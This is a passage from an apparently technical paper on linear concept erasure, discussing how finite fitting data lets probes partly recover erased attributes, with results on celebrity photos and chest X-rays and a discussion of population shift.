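This does not depend on how strong the concept was. For Gaussian classes, a probe using the exact remaining direction would have an AUROC of Φ(√((d − 1)/(2np(1 − p)))). With 4,096 dimensions and balanced classes, that is 0.82 for 10,000 examples, 0.61 for 100,000 and 0.54 for a million. A real probe would usually do worse, because it estimates the direction from its own data.

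The celebrity photographs provide a rough check of the formula. Each eraser was fitted on about 93,000 images, each represented by 768 numbers. For data of that size, the formula gives 0.55 if the attribute is balanced. Linear attackers without the task label averaged 0.538 to 0.554 on photographs of new people, compared with exactly 0.5 on the fitting data.

Conditional erasure needs enough examples in every subgroup. In the X-ray experiment, TC-LEACE had only about 100 fitting examples with a tube but no collapsed lung. Among new patients without a collapsed lung, logistic regression detected tubes slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE (AUROC 0.651 versus 0.608).

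More data from the original source cannot protect against every change in the population. If all activations move by the same vector, the class means stay equal, although the eraser restores the wrong shared mean. A change in how often labels occur together can separate the means. Suppose a second hospital has the same four group averages as in the earlier table, but a collapsed lung is present in half of the patients with a tube and half of those without one. The overall means become 5 with a tube and 11 without one. If the means were equal within each diagnosis, they would stay equal after this change, because they do not depend on how common the diagnosis is.

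The experiments give little evidence of how large this effect is in practice. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* tests on new patients and faces, but they come from the same datasets as the examples used for fitting. Holstege and colleagues removed the association between profession and gender in their biographies test data, but they measured how well classifiers predicted profession and didn't test whether gender had become readable again.
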